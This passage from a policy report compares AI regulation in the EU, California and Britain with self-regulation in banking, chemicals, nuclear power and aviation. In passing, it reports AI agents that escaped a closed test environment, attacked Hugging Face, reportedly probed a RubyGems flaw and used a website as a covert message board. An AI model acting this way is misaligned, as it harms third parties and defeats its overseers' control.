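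Both positions have support in the text, as Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, showed before any of these incidents. Pistillo, who works at the research group Apollo Research, separates testing a model from using it inside the company:

- Research and testing before a company puts the model to use are arguably exempt.
- Internal use is arguably covered, unless the company built the model specifically for scientific research and uses it for nothing else.
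- If the Act covers a model, the duty to assess and reduce its risks also applies to the period before its release.

The Hugging Face agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had already begun releasing GPT-5.6 when the attack started on July 10, so the Commission has a fairly strong argument that the duties applied to that model even during a test. The argument is weaker for the unreleased model. If OpenAI later releases it, the Commission can say that the duties applied all along, but if OpenAI never does, they may never apply. A company could therefore reduce its legal exposure by never releasing a model that misbehaved.

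The exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That probably doesn't settle the matter, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in a closed environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

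Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest remedies are poorly suited to the problem, because recalling a model that nobody can buy would achieve little. Pandit suggests cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem, which would have been more relevant in July than a ban on sales.

### Which incidents OpenAI reported

The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, which *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers reportable under the Act. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no report on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised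 message board.

OpenAI may not have broken the law in either case. Independent researchers say its agents tried to exploit a security flaw while using RubyGems. OpenAI says it could not confirm this, and that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and public information. Soares says the Act required the missing report, but Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, and suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly.

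Of these three incidents, OpenAI reported only the one that its victim had already announced. The researchers disclosed the RubyGems case. The European duty has therefore given officials some information, but these cases don't show that it led to the disclosure of an incident that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

### What Europe has postponed

The EU has also delayed rules before they took effect. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The same law added a ban, from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people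 without their consent.

Lawfare notes that the delay leaves the Commission's powers over general-purpose models untouched. But it weakens the claim that a statute offers certainty, because companies that prepared for 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, and others learned that waiting can work to their advantage. Still, a developer can rewrite its own safety framework in an afternoon, while the EU needed months of public legislative process to delay its rules.

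### California's first year

No fine under California's SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. The best-known allegation is still the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released models without the risk ratings it had promised in its own framework, which OpenAI disputes. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it developed and tested models without adequate safeguards, a much broader charge than missing risk ratings.

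There are no public incident figures either. SB 53 doesn't require the state's emergency office to publish anonymised annual summaries until 2027, and the individual reports are confidential. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the office has received no reports or dozens.

The number may well be low because the law covers so little. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. A second and third state law can therefore add penalties without covering any new kind of incident. A required report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary.

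Arnold and Llerena's best objection concerns the rule on deceptive models. A developer has to report deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but officials often can't judge that without the facts a report would contain. They also warn that a company has a reason to look less carefully if it has to report only what its risk assessments find and the law sets no minimum for those assessments.

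Legislators could fix these drafting faults. Arnold and Llerena want a wider definition, power for an agency to update it, and routine periodic reports for less urgent events, to keep the burden down. But the faults mean that SB 53 is not yet a demanding law, so we can learn little from its first year about whether developers would obey one.

### A British bill that has not arrived

In the King's Speech of July 2024, Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Ministers then postponed the bill, so when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the institute could not require the company to provide access.

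Governments' promises to regulate are voluntary commitments too, and this one has fared about as well as the weaker company pledges.

### The attempt to override state law

Opponents of state AI laws in the United States have tried since 2025 to get the federal government to override them. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that spring, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding.

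An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. Only Congress could grant the broad preemption the White House wants, and it seems to be moving away from that, since none of the three frontier AI bills would override stronger state laws.

Broad preemption looks unlikely once Democrats control Congress in January. A more plausible outcome is a bargain in which Congress passes national duties and overrides the state versions of them. Meanwhile, the threat of preemption weakens California's and New York's laws, because a company that expects a law to disappear has less reason to invest in complying with it.

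### What compliance costs a developer

Published estimates of compliance costs are a poor guide for frontier models. The European Commission's best-known figure, from its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, is €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for checking that it complies. A system of that value might be a hiring tool, but not a frontier model.

By a rough calculation, complying with SB 53 costs a developer much less than training a model the law covers. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. If one AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training the smallest such model takes about 69 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. If the developer hires 20 people to write its safety framework, run the required assessments and file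 reports, at $500,000 each including overheads, they cost $10 million a year. That is about 7% of the computing cost for the smallest model, or 1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

The extra cost is probably lower, because California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks. SB 53 also applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $10 million is less than 2% of revenue.

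The complaint about cost is stronger in Europe. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. On the same assumptions, the computing for the smallest such model costs $14 million, so the same 20 people would add about 70% to that cost. A small European developer might need fewer people, but it would still have to meet duties designed for much richer companies.

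Waiting for approval could cost a developer far more than paperwork. If each week of delay costs $10 million in profit, a 30-day review costs about $43 million, more than four times the annual cost of the compliance team. The MONITOR Act would make developers wait for approval, while SB 53 and the EU's Code do not. Cost estimates based on disclosure laws are therefore a poor guide to the cost of licensing.

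### Why some AI products reached Europe late

European customers have often waited longer than Americans for AI products, and companies have often blamed regulation. The best-known delays involved laws that have little to do with frontier safety.

| Product | What happened in Europe | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 | Privacy law: the Italian regulator objected to how OpenAI used personal data |
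| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch | Privacy law: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's AI assistant | Put on hold in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Privacy law: the Irish regulator questioned Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after American ones | Competition law: Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act |
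| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Reached the EU and Britain in February 2025, over two months after its American launch | Unclear, though the AI Act cannot explain the wait in Britain |

All these delays began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Abolishing the safety rules would not have brought Bard or Apple Intelligence to Europe any sooner, though companies may have held something back in anticipation of the Act, and a cautious legal department might count it as one more uncertainty on top of privacy law.

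In June 2026, Europeans lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of American export controls, not European safety rules.

### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Estimates of the lead vary depending on who measures it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, they ranged from about two months to about eight. With a lead that short, even a modest delay could matter, but a rule that delays releases has a very different effect from one that slows research.

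If a government review holds each finished model for a month while the developer keeps working on the next one, customers get every American model a month later. An eight-month lead in released models falls to seven months and stays there, while a two-month lead falls to one, which is a more serious loss. The developer's lead inside the laboratory is unchanged.

A rule that slows the research itself does more damage over time. If American developers progress 10% more slowly while Chinese developers keep their pace, the American lead shrinks by a tenth of a month every month, so a lead of *L* months lasts 10*L* months.

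| Slowdown in American research | A two-month lead lasts | An eight-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 years and 4 months | 13 years and 4 months |
| 10% | 1 year and 8 months | 6 years and 8 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 2 years and 8 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 1 year and 4 months |

Hiring 20 compliance staff is unlikely to slow a frontier developer's research by even 5%. The SAFE AI Act's limits on how quickly a developer's models may gain capabilities are meant to slow research, and could slow it by much more. Trump's worry about China is therefore a serious objection to that bill, a reasonable one to long reviews, and a weak one to SB 53. The table is also based on the assumption that Chinese developers learn nothing from American models. If they do learn from them, slower American progress would slow them too, and the American lead would last longer than the table shows.

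China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These requirements are closer to preclearance than anything in SB 53. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the American leaders, so binding rules and fast progress can coexist.

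That comparison is limited because the Chinese rules mainly concern political content and cover services offered to the public in China. A developer can therefore comply without testing whether its model helps build a biological weapon. The rules may also have slowed Chinese companies somewhat, but American restrictions on chip exports make it hard to tell how much.

Market rules like the EU's spread the burden beyond American companies, because they apply to any developer that sells in Europe. The Commission's August requests also went to companies in Asia. But a Chinese developer can still publish its model's weights for anyone to download, and the Commission would find it very hard to recall them.

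## What other industries show

The laws on frontier AI are too new to show how voluntary oversight and binding rules compare over decades. Investment banking, chemicals, nuclear power and aviation have longer records. In each, companies have done some of their own policing, sometimes well and sometimes disastrously.

### Investment banks that could leave at will

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered to supervise whole investment-banking groups instead of only the brokerages inside them. It directly oversaw five: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. No law required them to accept, but the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) gives two reasons they did. Joining let them use mathematical models to calculate how much capital their brokerages needed, which was more favourable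 to them than the standard rule. It also let them avoid restrictions that the European Union was going to place on American groups that no home regulator supervised as a whole.

In return, each bank had to hold capital equal to at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, keep enough liquid funds to survive a year without unsecured loans, and let inspectors examine its books. The SEC ran the programme with about 25 staff, and a team of three monitored each bank.

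By its own figures, Bear Stearns met the capital requirement throughout, including in the week of March 10, 2008, when lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it that weekend with help from the Federal Reserve. The programme did not limit leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its capital. Bear Stearns had a ratio of about 33 to 1, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out nearly all its capital. By late September Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision.

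The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then ended the programme. In his *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he wrote that the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". No agency had specific legal authority over the groups, and the banks could withdraw whenever they liked, which Cox said weakened the supervisors' mandate.

Cox had an interest in blaming the law instead of his own agency, and the inspector general found many problems that a statute would not have fixed. Supervisors knew that Bear Stearns had more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed and that its risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in them, but they made no effort to limit those holdings. The SEC approved four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them. It also let the banks' internal auditors do work that its own rule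 assigned to external auditors. Supervisors may have been lenient because they feared a bank would leave, but the inspector general did not establish that, or claim that poor supervision caused the collapse.

Binding supervision also failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve had full legal authority over Citigroup, which still needed a government rescue that November. The banks' record is therefore weaker evidence against voluntary oversight than Cox suggested, but it is strong evidence that a company can pass every agreed test and still fail if the tests measure the wrong things.

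AI is harder to supervise than banking in one way, because bank supervisors at least had an agreed measure of capital, while nobody has an equivalent measure of how safe a model is. But failures spread less easily in AI. Banks lend to one another, so one failure can quickly bring down the next, whereas a developer whose model causes harm does not make its rivals' models more dangerous.

### Chemical companies that marked their own work

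In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association ratified Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join.

The six codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, listed more than 100 management practices but did not require specific results. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. Each company set its own targets, scored its own progress and sent the score to the industry's trade association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. AI developers' safety frameworks work in much the same way.

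King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership made plants cleaner. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. A simple total in pounds would have treated arsenic like rubbing alcohol, so they weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

1. They divided a plant's emissions of each chemical by the size of spill that the law requires companies to report. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. Adding these up gave the plant's weighted emissions, *E*.
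2. They estimated the emissions, *E*\*, that one would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business that year.
3. They used the difference, *E* − *E*\*, put on a common scale, to measure how dirty the plant was compared with its peers.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving bigger plants more weight, and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

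Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than their peers. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, but this result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The researchers were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster.

Without the comparison with non-members, the programme would have looked like a success, because toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. The association, now the American Chemistry Council, still presents results for members alone. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% cut in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but a reader would need the figure for other companies to know what the programme contributed. A claim that the signatories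 of an AI pledge have improved their testing would likewise need a comparison with companies that didn't sign.

The programme may have improved the industry's reputation more than it reduced air pollution. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed its new body. Outsiders may have had good reason to be reassured, because there is some evidence that members had fewer accidents, though a sceptic would say the programme made bad companies harder to pick out.

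*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership in a self-regulation program prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66, or roughly 15% of the same starting rate, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, it makes sense that companies would work harder to prevent accidents than to cut emissions, since an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and make the news.

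### When outside auditors arrived

To remedy self-scoring, the association made an outside check compulsory from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with other companies before and after the change, using 1,136 plants, and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants.

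*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, suggests why. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had little left to improve.

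The chemical industry's audits are the closest precedent for those promised under the White House accord, which will also check controls rather than results. The industry's experience suggests that such audits are more likely to produce certificates than to reduce harm, unless someone also sets a standard for results.

Researchers could test the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme only because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to it. AI is harder to oversee because nobody publishes a comparable record of developers' escaped agents, failed safeguards or shortened tests.

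### Do voluntary programmes usually work?

The wider research on voluntary environmental programmes is not much more encouraging than the example of Responsible Care. A 2008 meta-analysis by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, covering more than 30,000 firms, found that participants did not improve more than non-participants overall. Programmes that relied on self-monitoring had the worst results.

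An average can hide programmes that work. The review by Vidovic and colleagues cites several studies that found real cuts in pollution. It also singles out two careful comparisons, which both found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, reduced emissions more than other plants did. Responsible Care modelled its own certification on that standard, so outside audits of management systems sometimes help, but researchers don't fully know when.

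Regulators' behavior seems to affect whether companies keep voluntary commitments. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because frequent inspections of everyone give a company a lasting reason to be careful, whereas a company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed.

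Companies with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a related paper by Toffel and Short, found that self-reporting violations was a sign of better behaviour later, but only at plants with clean records. Self-regulation therefore seems to work best for companies that already comply, which need it least. That is a serious problem for frontier AI, where one careless developer could do a great deal of damage.

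### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the risk the companies shared, since an accident at the worst plant could ruin even the companies that ran their own plants well.

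By 2010, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was inspecting each of 66 sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant and up to two weeks writing the report. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies, so the inspection covered how people behaved as well as what the manuals told them to do.

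INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The public never saw the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer did, and it charged plants with better grades lower premiums. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

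The system also depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO repeatedly reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators slept on duty. Its letters and extra inspections did not fix them. The NRC shut the plant in 1987, and after an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and Responsible Care had no equivalent.

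Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Running time measures reliability more than safety, although a plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly is probably well run. The improvement also wasn't due to INPO alone, since the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident and companies earned more from reactors that kept running.

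Two layers of inspection did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had demanded the checks that revealed the hole, but it had let the plant run past the original deadline for them.

Whether new nuclear companies will join INPO bears directly on AI oversight. In April, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that several nuclear start-ups, many with founders from the technology industry, were reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. In July, TerraPower became the first company with an advanced reactor design to join as a full member (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). Some of the others may follow, since many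 are still years from producing electricity. But newcomers that haven't lived through an industry disaster seem slower to accept that they share a reputation.

The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often. Camacho writes that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Good self-policing can therefore lead a government to weaken the regulator that the self-policing depends on.

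AI developers could copy much of INPO's design. Engineers from one company could inspect another, and a chief executive might take a bad grade more seriously if it were announced in front of rivals than if it came in a private report. A similar body for AI would cost more than governments now spend on testing. INPO paid industry salaries and had a 2010 budget of $99 million, almost ten times what CAISI gets.

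Competition would be a bigger obstacle in AI than in nuclear power. Power companies mostly served their own regions and lost little by teaching one another. An Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI would see secrets worth billions, and the companies would need to avoid breaking antitrust law. Inspecting reactors every two years is also useful because they change slowly, but an AI developer may release several models in that time.

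### Aviation's reporting systems

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first asked pilots and controllers to report their mistakes directly to it, but few people want to confess to the agency that can take away their licence. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation involved no crime or accident and the pilot has no recent violations.

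The bargain supports the argument that people are more candid when they don't fear punishment, but it doesn't justify leaving all reporting voluntary. The law still requires airlines to report accidents, which an independent federal board investigates. The confidential system adds reports of near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about.

The US government and the aviation industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA studied past crashes together, chose the measures likely to save the most lives and agreed to adopt them. One of the earliest measures was equipment that warns pilots of high ground ahead, which the FAA also made compulsory. By 2008 the risk of dying on an American commercial flight had fallen by 83%. New aircraft and new regulations also contributed,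 so voluntary work accounts for only part of the fall.

Information helps only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 85 times in a little over three years.

AI developers could adopt a similar reporting system fairly easily. Employees could report near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet during a test, to a body with no power to punish them, which could then warn every other developer. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet this way in late May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison with aviation is weaker for investigations, because independent investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders after a crash, while an AI developer usually owns the only records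 of what its agents did.

### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX also came from much of the same industry, under the same regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA has long lacked the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify parts on its behalf. These employees answer to both the FAA and the manufacturer. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, later obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The investigators also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when flight-control software on the 737 MAX activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered potentially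 catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result but did not tell the agency.

Boeing had strong reasons to play down the software. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

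After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It had the legal power to intervene but let the aircraft keep flying, so binding regulation failed as much as self-policing did. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still could not do all the work itself.

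A law that relied on developers' own staff or hired verifiers to approve AI models would carry the same danger, and regulatory capture would make it worse. AI regulators would also lack the decades of design standards and accident data that the FAA had, and even with those, the FAA missed a fault in one system on an updated version of an old aircraft.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, the Tuck School of Business' account of Andrew King's research, lists three features of effective programmes: pressure from governments or campaign groups, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. The four industries suggest other features. The table is a rough judgement because none of the conditions has a precise measure.

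| Case | Credible threat of law | Outside checks | Shared reputation | Few members | Visible failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's bank programme | Weak | Weak | Partly | Yes | Only at the end | Failure |
| Responsible Care | Partly | None at first, then audits of management systems | Yes | No | Accidents more than pollution | No faster cut in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
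| INPO | Strong | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probable success |
| Aviation safety reporting and teamwork | Strong | Strong | Yes | No | Yes | Probable success |
| Certification of the 737 MAX | Strong on paper | Weak | Partly | Yes | Only after the crashes | Failure |
| Frontier AI | Growing | Patchy | Partly | Yes, apart from open and foreign models | Partly | Too early to tell |

These cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. They do show that having few members isn't enough, since the SEC's oversight failed with only five banks to watch. A strong law isn't enough either, since oversight of the 737 MAX failed despite one. In both successes, outsiders could see how companies actually operated, and a regulator could act on what they found.

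The threat of law is now more credible for AI than when companies signed the 2023 pledges, but a threat works best when it is steady. Short and Toffel found that close, regular surveillance helped, but American developers have faced long periods of encouragement interrupted by sudden interventions, such as the export controls on Anthropic's models.

Governments and companies could improve outside checks faster than any of the other conditions. An INPO team watches a company at work, compares it with its peers and tells a regulator with real powers if it finds something serious. Neither the government's testers nor the auditors planned under the accord do this yet.

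It is less clear whether developers share a reputation. If an accident led governments to shut down every frontier model, each company would have a strong interest in its rivals' safety. But Anthropic might gain customers from an OpenAI failure, as no power company did from Three Mile Island, and that would give it less reason to help a careless rival improve. The incidents of 2026 have so far produced only a one-page accord, whereas Three Mile Island frightened the whole nuclear industry into acting together.

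AI developers are few enough for their leaders to meet in one room, as six did at the White House. But a single outsider can weaken an agreement, as in the two-firm example. The developers' agreement leaves out Chinese developers and anyone who modifies a model with downloadable weights. INPO had no such gap, because nobody could run a reactor in the United States without the NRC's permission.

AI failures are only sometimes visible. Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it, but Services Australia did not notice the breach of its Medicare portal. When the harm is hard to see, AI failures are more like chemical pollution than plane crashes, and Responsible Care did worst on pollution.
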